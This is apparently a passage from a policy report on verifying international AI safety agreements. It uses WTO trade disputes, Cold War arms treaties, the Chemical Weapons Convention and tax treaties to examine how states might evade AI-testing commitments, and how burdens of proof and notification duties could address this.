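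Argentina suspended exports of raw hides in 1985, replaced the suspension with a 15 percent duty in 1992, and admitted the tanning industry's observers a year later. This left hardly any period of normal trade to serve as a baseline for comparing exports before and after the observers arrived. The same could happen with a new AI agreement if a government passed its neutral law before the first year of testing was over.

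The European side defeated the Argentine rule on another ground, without having to show that exports had fallen. The GATT also requires states to administer customs rules reasonably and impartially, and the panel found that letting an interested industry watch its suppliers' exports did not meet that standard. Drafters of an AI agreement could likewise include duties about procedure, such as publishing the reasons for each exemption, because a breach of those is much easier to prove than a loss of safety.

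Better data do not always settle a dispute. In December 2012 Australia required all cigarettes, whoever made them, to come in plain, drab packs. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained mainly that the rule restricted trade more than necessary and burdened trademarks without justification. The dispute depended largely on whether the packs reduced smoking.

Smoking had been falling in Australia for years. The government introduced larger health warnings together with the plain packs and raised tobacco taxes a year later. In the roughly three years after the change, an average of 17.2 percent of Australians smoked, down from 19.4 percent in the period before. An economist working for Australia attributed about 0.55 percentage points, or a quarter, of this fall to the new packs and warnings together. Experts for the other side used much the same survey data and found no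 effect.

The panel thought the packs and warnings had contributed to the decline, but the burden of proof also mattered, because the complaining states had to show that plain packaging could not help to reduce smoking. In 2018 the panel held that they had failed to show this. On appeal, Honduras objected that the panel had criticised its experts' statistics on technical grounds it had never raised with the parties. The Appellate Body agreed that this was unfair but upheld the result in 2020.

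A verifier of an AI agreement could not expect this much survey data. If a country released twenty advanced models in a year, a few delays or cancelled projects could explain a large change in the number tested.

### When a state withholds the evidence

Often only the accused state has the decisive documents. In the aircraft dispute, the panel asked Canada for the terms of a loan that had financed a sale to an American airline. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet made out a prima facie case and that the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were too weak.

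The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both of Canada's reasons. A panel may need information to decide whether there is a prima facie case, and a state that waits until it thinks its opponent has made one is acting as judge in its own case. On secrecy, Canada itself had asked for the special protections. The panel had adopted Canada's draft procedures with one change, and Canada later asked the Appellate Body to use the same ones.

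When a state refuses to provide information, a panel may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the information would probably have hurt that state's case. The Appellate Body stressed that this is ordinary reasoning from the facts, including the refusal itself, and not a punishment.

Even so, Brazil lost this part of the case. The panel had declined to draw the inference because Brazil had offered too little evidence that the loan was below market rates. The Appellate Body wrote that it might well have decided differently but that the panel had made no legal error. It left the finding of "not proven" in place and noted that Brazil could bring another complaint. Brazil did, and in 2002 another panel found that some of Canada's aircraft financing was an illegal subsidy.

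Canada benefited from its refusal for about three years, and trade law usually requires no compensation for that kind of delay. An AI agreement that left adverse inferences entirely to a tribunal's discretion would give states the same incentive to refuse. The drafters could instead require the tribunal to presume that records are unfavourable to a party that refuses a reasonable request for them. The WTO's subsidy agreement partly does this for one class of cases, in which panels "should" draw adverse inferences from a failure to cooperate.

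A strict rule has a serious drawback, because innocent states also keep secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues' report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he worried they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. Many governments concluded that he was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles.

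### Proving that something is not happening

Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetry that affects all verification. A state can easily prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder because the evidence would have to cover every place the capability might be. Similarly, a government can show an inspector its laws and how it enforces them, but it would struggle to show that it was not secretly counteracting them.

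The report explains that verifiers cope with this by keeping accounts of anything a state has in limited supply, such as advanced chips, as well as checking the state's declarations for errors and omissions. If a country has 100,000 of these chips and can account for 93,000, then undeclared work can use at most 7,000. The report adds that secret production of chips would make such accounts misleading.

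Neutral laws make this problem partly easier for the verifier, because they are public and nobody has to search for them. It is still hard for a government to prove that it is not using such a law to defeat the agreement's purpose. The accounting method suggests a way around this, although the report does not apply it to legislation. The verifier could ask for a list of every large model that the country's laboratories finished that year and what happened to each. In the invented case, the list might show two models abandoned and twenty sold to businesses without tests. The verifier would then know how many models had gone untested, and the government would not have to prove that it meant well.

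### What each burden costs

The Appellate Body said in the wool shirts case that the amount and kind of evidence needed would vary from case to case. Neither it nor the Argentine panel, which used the phrase "clearly and convincingly", expressed the standard as a probability. Probabilities still help in thinking about AI agreements, because they make the drawbacks of each rule visible. The figures in the following example are invented.

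Suppose that a verifier reviews 1,000 new laws and practices, and that 50 of them, or 5 percent, hollow out an agreement. A warning sign, such as a sharp fall in the number of tests, appears in 80 percent of these real cases and in 10 percent of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 40 real cases and 95 innocent measures. The chance that a flagged measure is a real case is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30 percent.

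A sign that catches 80 percent of real cases still produces more false alarms than true ones, even with a small error rate, because innocent measures are so common.

A second, independent sign of the same quality would appear in 32 of the 40 real cases and, on average, in 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones. The chance that a case with both signs is real rises to 32 / 41.5, or about 77 percent.

We can use the same figures to compare three rules about the burden of proof, under two assumptions. The first is that a government's failure to explain a measure convincingly is as good a sign as the fall in tests, so governments with something to hide fail 80 percent of the time and innocent governments 10 percent. The second is that an accuser who gets no explanation at all needs three independent signs.

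| Who bears the burden | Measures governments must explain | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | Innocent measures condemned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser throughout | 0 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| The accused from the start | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| The accused, after one warning sign | 135 | 32 | 18 | about 10 |

Putting the whole burden of proof on the accuser almost eliminates false accusations but misses nearly half of the real cases. The rule probably works less well than the table shows, because an accuser without access to records would rarely find three good signs.

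Putting the burden of proof on the accused from the start catches more real cases than the alternatives. But 95 of its 135 findings would be wrong, and governments would have to justify every law that touched on AI. The United States and China seem very unlikely to agree to that, or to respect the findings if they did.

Shifting the burden of proof after a warning sign resembles the WTO's approach and seems the best of the three options for most purposes, although almost a quarter of the findings would still be wrong. How much those errors matter depends on the consequences of a finding. A 30 percent chance that a measure defeats a commitment's purpose is plenty of reason to ask a government for an explanation. A 77 percent chance might justify asking it to amend a definition, but would be a poor basis for sanctions.

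The result also depends on how common real cases are assumed to be. If only 1 percent of measures were real cases, a measure showing both signs would have about a 39 percent chance of being one. If 20 percent were, the chance would be about 94 percent. Two rival governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same evidence proved anything, because one started out trusting the other less. This is a good argument for having a body independent of both weigh the evidence.

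The jump from 30 to 77 percent also requires the signs to be independent. If the number of tests and the number of test reports sent abroad both come from the same government register, one clerical error could make both figures fall. Suppose that among the flagged measures the additional sign appears in 90 percent of the real cases but also in half of the innocent ones, because the same error often causes both signs. The chance that a measure showing both signs is a real case is then 36 / 83.5, or only about 43 percent. If the additional sign just repeats the existing one, the chance stays at 30 percent.

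The European evidence about the Argentine tanners may have had this weakness. The article, the editorial, the association's statement and the politician's remarks are four items, but some could easily have come from the same slaughterhouse complaints. A verifier should ask where each item came from before counting it. Inspection records, company accounts and customers' testimony can all be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

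A government's refusal to provide records can also be a sign of guilt, but how much it counts depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose the verifier already puts the chance of guilt at 77 percent when the government refuses to open its files. If guilty governments refuse 60 percent of the time and innocent ones 30 percent, the chance rises to about 87 percent. A refusal to open files on a military laboratory would not change the estimate if any government would keep them closed.

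## Can a measure be challenged if it breaks no rule?

Evidence is of little use to an accuser who can't name a broken promise. In the invented case, the state with the consumer protection act has kept its promise under its own definition of "release", and opening all its files would only confirm this. So its partner needs a complaint that doesn't depend on a breach.

Since 1947, trade law has let states challenge measures that break no rule. Article XXIII:1(b) of the GATT lets a state complain about another state's measure "whether or not it conflicts with the provisions of this Agreement", if the measure has taken away a benefit the complaining state could expect from the agreement. Lawyers call this a non-violation complaint, though GATT (1989) notes that the member states had never defined the term precisely.

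The idea of challenging a measure that breaks no rule is older than the GATT. *Jamieson Greer on the Non-Violation Remedy* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, traces it to a League of Nations conference in London in 1933. Officials there wanted to cut tariffs and knew that governments could replace a tariff with a domestic rule that kept imports out just as well. The League's secretariat listed such rules, beginning with veterinary regulations used for protection. Because it doubted the list could be complete, it also drafted a general clause on "equitable treatment", which developed into the GATT's wording. According to the post, governments did try to list every such policy, contrary to a speech in which Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that the GATT's drafters had not. Later trade agreements covered every item on the list. The list has also been more useful than the general clause,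 because states have rarely won with the clause.

### Measure, benefit and loss

To win, a state must show that another government applied a measure, that the complaining state could reasonably expect some benefit from the agreement, and that the measure reduced or removed this benefit. A WTO panel explained these elements at length in 1998, in a dispute between the United States and Japan over photographic film.

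A measure doesn't have to be a law. The panel was willing to count non-binding official advice if companies are likely to follow it. Decisions that companies make entirely on their own don't count. In the invented case, the measure would be the act, and the partner would have to show a connection between it and the laboratories' switch to business contracts.

The benefit a complaining state can claim under a deal depends on what it could foresee when it made the deal. During the Second World War, Australia subsidised two fertilisers, ammonium sulphate and sodium nitrate. Chile, which exported sodium nitrate, later negotiated a promise that Australia would admit that fertiliser duty-free. Australia then ended the sodium nitrate subsidy but kept the one for ammonium sulphate. No rule forbade this, but in 1950 a GATT working party sided with Chile because, when it negotiated the promise, Chile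 had reason to assume that Australia would not end the sodium nitrate subsidy before the other.

The film panel turned this reasoning into two presumptions that either side can rebut. It presumed that the complaining state had not foreseen a measure adopted after the deal, but had foreseen one published before it. A defending state can't defeat the complaint just by showing that the treaty allowed the measure. If states had to foresee every lawful measure, they could never bring this kind of complaint.

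A loss means that the measure upset the competitive relationship the deal had created between imports and domestic goods. The complaining state does not have to prove intent, although doing so may make a panel more willing to accept that the measure caused the loss.

The timing would help the partner in the invented case, because the act came a year after the agreement. But the agreement left the definition of "release" to national law, so the government could argue that the partner should have expected a national definition. The partner's best reply is that it expected a definition, but not one under which supplying forty thousand businesses would not count as release. A GATT panel accepted a similar argument in 1990.

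### Subsidies that undid a tariff promise

In 1962 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, promised to admit soya beans, rapeseed and other oilseeds duty-free. In 1966 it began to subsidise its own oilseeds because, according to the introduction to the subsidy regulation, European producers would suffer "if the effects of the removal of import barriers were not offset".

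The regulation set a target price, usually above the world price, and the Community paid the difference to companies that processed European seed. In June 1989 the target for sunflower seed was about 61 ECU (the Community's unit of account) per 100 kilograms. Officials put the market price at 28, so the basic subsidy was 33. A deduction for overproduction cut this to about 21.

A hypothetical market shows how such a scheme affects a tariff promise. Suppose the world price is 100 and the tariff was 20. At a price of p, buyers want 220 - p tonnes and domestic farmers grow p - 60 tonnes.

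| | Buyers pay | Farmers receive | Demand | Domestic crop | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff of 20 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| No tariff | 100 | 100 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| No tariff, farmers guaranteed 120 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| World price falls to 90, no guarantee | 90 | 90 | 130 | 30 | 100 |
| World price falls to 90, farmers guaranteed 120 | 90 | 120 | 130 | 60 | 70 |

Abolishing the tariff should have doubled imports from 40 to 80. With the guarantee, they reach only 60, and domestic farmers grow as much as they did under the tariff. Foreign farmers who cut their price to 90 still can't take business from domestic farmers. Yet imports have risen by half since the deal, so the government can claim that trade is flourishing.

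The Community made this claim when the United States complained. The Community's imports had grown from 4.5 million tonnes in 1966 to 20.4 million in 1988, partly because it had grown from six members to twelve. The panel answered, in a report held in the WTO's archive, that a tariff promise, like the national treatment rule, concerns the conditions of competition rather than the volume of trade. If a state had to wait for its exports to fall before complaining, it could complain only after the harm had occurred.

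The Community also argued that the GATT expressly allows subsidies to domestic producers. The panel agreed, but held that governments negotiate tariff cuts on the assumption that nobody will systematically cancel their effect on prices. In 1962 the United States knew that the Community was working on a common farm policy and must have expected it to merge its members' existing subsidies into one scheme, but could not have foreseen one that protected farmers completely from the price of imports.

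In a statement published by the WTO, the Community said that the findings raised "many fundamental problems" of interpretation. It then replaced the scheme with one that paid farmers by the hectare. The Community argued that the 1990 panel had objected to subsidies that protected farmers "completely", and that under the new scheme farmers would feel at least some changes in price.

GATT's *Follow-up on the Panel Report* (1992), by the same panel members, rejected this. They wrote that their earlier conclusions were inseparable from the reasoning behind them. The new payments still went only to oilseeds, and farmers had to prove a harvest to collect the full amount. The Community had calculated the payment by subtracting an expected market price of 163 ECU a tonne from a target of 325.5, then multiplying the remaining 162.5 by an average yield of 2.36 tonnes a hectare, which gave about 384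 ECU a hectare. The payment therefore still covered the gap between target and market price, but per hectare instead of per tonne. A state that follows the wording of an AI agreement while defeating its purpose can treat a ruling the same way, and anyone who writes such rulings should expect this.

### The film that Japanese shops did not stock

Japan cut its tariffs on photographic film in three rounds of trade talks that ended in 1967, 1979 and 1994. The American company Kodak still sold less there than it thought it should, and the United States accused Japan of replacing the tariffs with neutral rules. These included official advice on modernising wholesale distribution, a law that regulated large shops, and limits on prizes and gifts in sales promotions. Japanese documents from the period used the word *taisaku*, which the United States translated as "countermeasures" against foreign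 competition. Japan preferred "measures in response", and two translation experts said the right word depended on the context.

According to the United States, the advice had helped the Japanese makers Fuji and Konica bind wholesalers to them, while the shop law restricted the stores most likely to sell foreign film. The WTO report records Japan's reply that every earlier successful complaint had concerned a subsidy or tariff on a specific product. The panel went further than those cases and accepted that a rule that treated domestic and foreign goods alike could cancel a tariff promise. But it required detailed proof, and the American case failed on the facts.

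The timing weakened the claim that government advice had led Fuji and Konica to tie up their wholesalers, because they had almost finished doing so before the government issued some of that advice. Film distribution also looked much the same in other countries, including the United States. The shop law, too, had become looser. The normal closing time had moved from six to eight in the evening since 1967, and the number of days a year on which large shops had to close had fallen from 48 to 24. The United States answered that large shops would have spread even faster without the law. The panel doubted that a tariff promise protects hopes about how a market will develop, and said it would normally expect to see that conditions had become worse since the deal.

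The United States had only scattered examples concerning promotions, such as an abandoned 1987 plan to give away Kodak cameras with McDonald's meals. It also argued that the measures did more harm together than separately. Japan replied that "nothing combined with nothing is still nothing". The panel thought a combined effect was possible in principle but found no evidence of one.

*The Kodak-Fuji Film Case at the WTO* (Congressional Research Service, 1998) notes that the panel did not address the general question of market barriers in Japan. The ruling therefore does not prove that the Japanese market was open.

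The argument about combined effects deserves more attention in an AI agreement. Suppose that a narrow definition excludes 30 percent of advanced models from testing, an understaffed agency fails to review 30 percent of the rest, and a secrecy law holds back 30 percent of the remaining reports. The partner would then receive reports on about 34 of every 100 models (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). A government could defend each measure as modest. The verifier would have to show how the measures interact, which is possible here because each one applies only to the models left by the previous one.

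An outdated compute threshold, by contrast, would be a weak basis for a non-violation complaint. Both parties knew the number when they signed, and neither government has done anything since. The benefit has shrunk because technology has advanced, and the film panel would probably have treated the partner's disappointed expectation as a hope about how the market would develop. A duty to review the threshold, like the one in the palm oil cases, would serve the partner better.

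### What the winner gets

A state that wins a non-violation complaint can't make the other side withdraw the measure. The panel may only recommend that the two governments find a mutually satisfactory adjustment, which can include compensation. If they fail, the winner may get permission to suspend trade concessions of its own. The oilseeds panel relied on this limit to the remedy when the Community accused it of rewriting the treaty. It said the Community was free to go on subsidising its farmers but might have to offer compensation. In late 1992, after the United States had threatened heavy duties on European white wine, the Community agreed to limit the area on which it subsidised oilseeds.

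This remedy suits trade because each side has something of similar value to withhold. In an AI agreement, the partner's equivalent would be to stop testing some of its own models, which would make both countries less safe. Drafters would do better to let a successful complainant claim extra inspections or a stricter definition.

States had brought only eight non-violation complaints to a decision before the film case. The complaining side won five, and the GATT's members adopted the reports in three of those. No state appears to have won one since the WTO began work in 1995. The film panel's reason for caution was that states negotiate the rules they agree to follow and do not expect to be challenged for following them. The United States has still called the non-violation complaint the right way to challenge measures that a government defends on security grounds, according to *Non-Violation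 Claims Against National Security Measures* (2019).

Some economists think the clause matters more than this record suggests. In *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions* (2001), Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger argued that the clause lets governments bargain over tariffs and leave almost everything else out of the negotiations. In their model, governments care about each other's domestic laws only because those laws affect market access. Two governments can therefore set a level of access by agreeing on tariffs, and each can then write its own labour and environmental laws. If one of them relaxes a standard so that its factories produce more cheaply and imports fall, it owes the other a tariff cut that restores the old level of access.

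A clause could have this effect even if states seldom used it, because a government that expects a complaint may decide not to adopt the measure. But the argument requires a tribunal that can tell when access has fallen, and the film case suggests that tribunals often can't. It also requires a shared metric for what each side has gained. An AI agreement could count the models tested before anyone outside the laboratory can use them, but a state could keep that count up by testing many unimportant models.

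### Good faith and a treaty's purpose

Most treaties have no clause like the GATT's, so a state would have to rely on the general law of treaties if its partner defeated an agreement's purpose without breaking its rules. The main text is the Vienna Convention of 1969. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith. The UN lawyers who drafted it considered adding that a party must not frustrate a treaty's object and purpose, meaning what the treaty is meant to achieve, but left this out because they decided good faith already implied it. Article 18 does spell out such a duty, but only for the period before a treaty takes effect, when a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

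The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, enforced the unwritten duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose in 1986. It held that the United States had deprived a friendship treaty with Nicaragua of its object and purpose by attacking the country and imposing a trade embargo. Few neutral laws are as severe as those acts. In a 1988 case, the court wrote that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist".

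The WTO's Appellate Body was stricter still in 2003. Under the rules on dumping (selling exports unfairly cheaply), a government may start an investigation only if enough domestic producers support it. The United States had begun paying the resulting duties to companies that supported a case, which gave them an obvious reason to support one. A panel thought this defeated the purpose of the requirement and suggested that the United States had not acted in good faith. The Appellate Body reversed both findings because the text required a certain level of support, regardless of the producers' motives, but it still ruled against the American law on a different ground.

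Article 31 is more useful to a verifier. It requires interpreters to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the agreement in the invented case had not defined "release", this rule would make it hard to argue that a model with forty thousand business customers was unreleased. But the agreement explicitly lets each state define the word, and an interpreter can't easily use the treaty's purpose to override that permission.

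A ruling on whaling suggests that even an explicit permission has limits. The 1946 whaling convention lets each government license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia complained that Japan was using such licences for commercial whaling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice asked whether the programme was a reasonable way to pursue the research Japan had described, and declined to examine Japan's real motives. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, and after several seasons it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. The court ruled that the licences fell outside the exemption. A verifier could apply the same test to a government whose leading AI laboratories had all registered as research institutes.

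Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend or end a treaty in response to another party's material breach. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A measure that violates no provision doesn't qualify, however damaging it is. A state that protested such a measure by stopping the tests it had agreed to run could therefore be the first to break the agreement, unless it used a withdrawal clause.

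### The SS-19 and the reinterpreted treaty

The first US-Soviet arms treaties had no tribunal that could decide such questions. Satellites did most of the checking under these treaties, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). They could show that a missile had grown, but not whether it now counted as "heavy".

The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators could not agree on a definition of "heavy". The American delegation put on record that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest existing light one, the Soviet SS-11. The Soviet delegation did not accept this definition.

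American intelligence soon observed tests of a new Soviet missile, the SS-19. It had roughly 50% more volume than the SS-11 and could carry about three times the weight, and the Soviet Union put it into converted SS-11 silos. The United States raised the matter in 1975 in a joint commission that the two countries had created for such disputes. Melvin Laird, who had been defence secretary when the agreement was signed, later accused the Soviet Union of cheating, but the State Department told Congress in 1978 that the missile's size did not violate the agreement.

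The department was right about the law, because a unilateral statement does not bind a state that has refused to accept it. Even a non-violation complaint would probably have failed, because the Soviet refusal in 1972 gave the United States good reason to expect a larger missile. The SALT II treaty of 1979 finally defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the heaviest light missile then deployed, which was the SS-19 itself. The treaty never took effect, although both sides said they would respect its limits.

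The other dispute began in Washington and concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences in space. In 1983 President Reagan launched a programme to study such defences, many of them based on lasers and other new technology. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced a reinterpretation of the treaty on television in October 1985, so nobody had to detect it. He said the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new physical principles.

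Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had supplied the argument. The treaty described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which Sofaer took to limit the ban to the technology of 1972. An agreed statement attached to the treaty said the parties would discuss limits on systems based on other principles if these were created. Sofaer argued that this statement would be pointless if the treaty already banned such systems. His critics answered that "currently" showed the list was only an example, and that the statement dealt with new systems on land, where the treaty allowed a small defence.

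Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the new reading, as did the Soviet government. Within days the administration said that it considered the new reading justified but would keep its programme within the stricter one. Senator Sam Nunn concluded from the record that officials had presented the stricter reading to the Senate when it approved the treaty in 1972. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond that reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

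The American government could stretch a definition in the treaty, but Congress controlled the budget and had its own record of what the treaty meant. The Soviet Union had no comparable check. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably have the same imbalance, so the parties should put their shared understanding of key terms in writing when they sign.

### Writing the purpose into the rule

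Drafters can also make purpose part of the obligation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list of substances. It covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for them, except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is therefore lawful for treating drinking water but counts as a chemical weapon when it is put in a bomb.

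The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals determine what states must declare and inspectors must check. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the lists did not include that family of chemicals, but using it as a weapon was still illegal. Member states added such agents to the lists the following year. An AI agreement could similarly use its compute threshold to trigger routine checks, while its obligations also applied below the threshold.

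The words "types and quantities" matter because inspectors can't observe a government's intentions, but they can compare its stockpile with the use it claims. An AI agreement could take the same approach and say that a model counts as released once anyone outside the laboratory can use it, unless the number and kind of users are consistent with testing. A verifier could then easily tell that a model available to forty thousand businesses had been released.

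But a purpose clause can have loopholes too. The chemical convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Governments argued for years about whether the law enforcement provision covered such chemicals. In 2021 the convention's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that it did not cover their use in aerosol form.

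Tax treaties deal with purpose more directly. Many of them reduce the tax that one country takes from dividends paid to residents of the other, which gives companies from third countries a reason to route their income through a treaty partner. In 2017 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, added a principal purpose test to its model treaty. Under this test, a tax authority may refuse a treaty benefit if it is "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The taxpayer can keep the benefit by showing that granting it accords with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions.

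In an example from the OECD's guidance, a company owns shares in a foreign company, whose country would tax the dividends at 25 percent. Shortly before a payment, the shareholder assigns the right to the dividends to a bank in a third country, whose treaty reduces the tax to zero. On a dividend of $1 million, this saves $250,000. From the timing, the saving and the lack of any other obvious reason, the tax authority can reasonably conclude that the shareholder assigned the dividends to avoid the tax, even if no memo admits it. By contrast, a company that builds a real factory abroad, and chooses the country partly for its tax treaty, keeps the treaty's benefit because the treaty is meant to encourage such investment.

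Tax lawyers complain that the test is vague, and that "one of the principal purposes" sets a low bar because most businesses think about tax. A version for states would have to be more cautious. Under it, an exemption might not count if it is reasonable to conclude that avoiding safety tests was one of its principal purposes, unless the government shows that the exemption serves the aims of the agreement. In the invented case, a verifier could point out that the laboratories changed their contracts soon after the act took effect, and that the drafters could have limited their definition to consumer law.

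The harder question is who would judge a government's purposes. A tax authority can judge a company's purposes itself and send a bill, which the company can challenge in court. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other judge it in this way, so a clause allowing challenges to measures that break no rule would need an independent panel, or at least a requirement that the accused government answer in writing.

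## How would such a measure come to light?

An independent panel can only judge a measure that somebody has noticed. The partner in the invented case would notice quickly, because it expected about twenty test results and received none. If the new definition of "release" had cut the number from twenty to fourteen, the partner might have blamed a slow year. The act would be public, but it could go unnoticed among everything else a government publishes. The Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules and notices, ran to more than 100,000 pages in 2024.

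Trade officials have dealt with this problem mainly by making governments tell each other about new rules. Economists have searched records on thousands of products for signs that governments were replacing one kind of trade barrier with another. For AI, researchers propose checking chips, training runs and test results directly, and questioning the people who work with them.

### What governments must tell each other

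Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that drafts a product rule must notify the other WTO members while it can still change the text. This duty applies if the draft may significantly affect trade and either departs from international standards or covers something for which none exist. The notice names the products covered and the rule's aim. Other members can ask for the full draft, and the agreement's committee recommends giving them at least sixty days to comment. The government must take their comments into account but does not have to follow them. In an emergency, it may adopt the rule first and notify members afterwards.

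A member that remains unhappy can raise a "specific trade concern", which means questioning the other government in front of the whole committee, though this does not lead to a ruling. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a German foundation, officials send each other thousands of notifications a year and often raise concerns on behalf of their companies. Governments deal with most of these concerns in committee, and only a handful become formal disputes.

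The committee on food safety and animal and plant health has the longest record of success. The WTO (2026) counts 640 concerns raised there since 1995. Members have reported 326 of them as resolved and 75 as partly resolved, which together make up 63 percent. In the Council for Trade in Goods, which covers all goods, the share is only 35 percent of 241 concerns, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

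Both figures depend on the complaining members, who decide whether to call a concern resolved and often don't reply when the secretariat asks. For the food safety count, the secretariat wrote to 39 members and heard from 25. Some concerns also go on for years. A WTO overview from 2025 lists 79 food safety concerns discussed during the period under review, and ten of them had come up at least sixteen times, which takes more than five years at three meetings a year. In 2026, the United States complained in the Council for Trade in Goods that many written questions had gone unanswered for years, according to Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions transparency at goods council meeting*.

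A more basic weakness is that the government drafting a rule decides whether it needs to notify anyone. The officials who wrote the consumer protection act in the invented case could honestly say that it had nothing to do with testing AI. An AI agreement would need a trigger for notice that leaves less to officials' judgement. For example, it could require notice of any draft law that defines a term used in the agreement, so a government would have to report a new definition of "release" whatever the law was about.

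Members of the European Union must send the European Commission their draft technical rules, including rules for online services, and normally wait three months before adopting them. In 1996 the European Court of Justice held that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that a government had failed to send. This gives governments a reason to comply, and gives any company that dislikes a rule a reason to check whether the government sent it. The United States and China share no court that could do this, but an agreement between them could say that a definition doesn't count under it until the other side has received it. The partner in the invented case could then insist on the ordinary meaning of "release".

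### Subsidies that governments do not report

Many governments neglect notification, though hardly anyone would object to it in principle. WTO members must report all their subsidies every two years, and a member that has none must file a "nil" report. The latest reports were due on 30 June 2025. Sixteen months later, 73 members had filed and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The share of members that file has fallen from 77 percent for 1995 to 44 percent for 2025. At the meeting where these figures were presented, the committee was still reviewing a Russian report from 2019.

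Members do much better with goods notifications as a whole. By the secretariat's count, they had met 78.7 percent of those requirements by the end of 2025. Some governments probably keep quiet about subsidies because a report could invite a complaint, but members at the October meeting also spoke of too few staff and poor coordination between ministries. The secretariat had invited 33 members to a training project to help them prepare their reports, and only nine had accepted. The other 24 may not want to report, or they may be too short of staff even to attend.

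A member can also report another member's subsidies. In October 2011 the United States gave the subsidies committee a list of nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones that the two governments had not reported. It had compiled the list largely from public documents. Compiling such a list would be harder for AI exemptions that a ministry grants by letter, so the agreement would have to require their publication.

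Nil reports would be useful for AI too. If a government says nothing about exemptions, its partner can't tell whether it has none or has forgotten to list them. If the government instead signs a statement that no laboratory is exempt, it makes a factual claim, and a false one would be an ordinary breach of the agreement.

### Reviews and outside monitors

Notifications arrive one at a time, which makes it hard to see how several modest measures work together. The WTO's Trade Policy Reviews cover a member's whole trade policy. The secretariat and the government under review each write a report, and the other members then question the government. The four largest traders are reviewed every three years, the next sixteen every five years and most others every seven. WTO rules prevent members from using a review as the basis for a dispute, which should make governments a little more candid.

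The same method could reveal that a narrow definition, a small budget and a secrecy law were together removing most of what an AI agreement had promised. But three years would be too long to wait, because Anthropic was calling for a lower compute threshold less than three years after Biden's order set one.

The WTO secretariat also counts new trade measures between reviews. In the first half of 2026, members introduced 333 measures that restricted trade or at least did not ease it, compared with 300 in all of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *WTO members add more trade restrictions in six months than in 2025* (2026).

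Global Trade Alert, an independent project, keeps a much longer list. Simon Evenett, a trade economist, launched it from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland in 2009, after the G20 governments had promised to avoid new protectionism during the financial crisis. Its staff collect laws, decrees and ministry announcements without waiting for governments to report them. They mark a measure red if it almost certainly discriminates against foreign companies, amber if it probably does, and green if it opens the market. They recorded about 3,000 new restrictions for 2023. The WTO's own list of new restrictions on goods had around 200 for that year. Much of the difference comes from subsidies, which the WTO counts separately.

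Global Trade Alert's count for a given year keeps growing as the staff find older measures. A fair comparison of two years therefore uses counts taken after the same delay, since otherwise the more recent year's count will be too low. A list of AI measures would need the same correction. It would also need different criteria for its colour coding, because the consumer protection act treats foreign and domestic laboratories alike and would probably get no mark under Global Trade Alert's. The editors of an AI list would have to ask whether a measure changes which models, companies or incidents a commitment covers. They would also have to look beyond AI laws, because a measure such as a general hiring freeze can affect a commitment without mentioning AI.

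### How economists caught Turkey replacing tariffs

In its 1998 review of Turkey, the WTO brought up import barriers that the country had recently introduced. Turkey replied that they were "intended to protect consumers or the environment". Any one of the barriers might have had that purpose. Limão and Tovar (2009) examined all of them together in *Policy Choice*.

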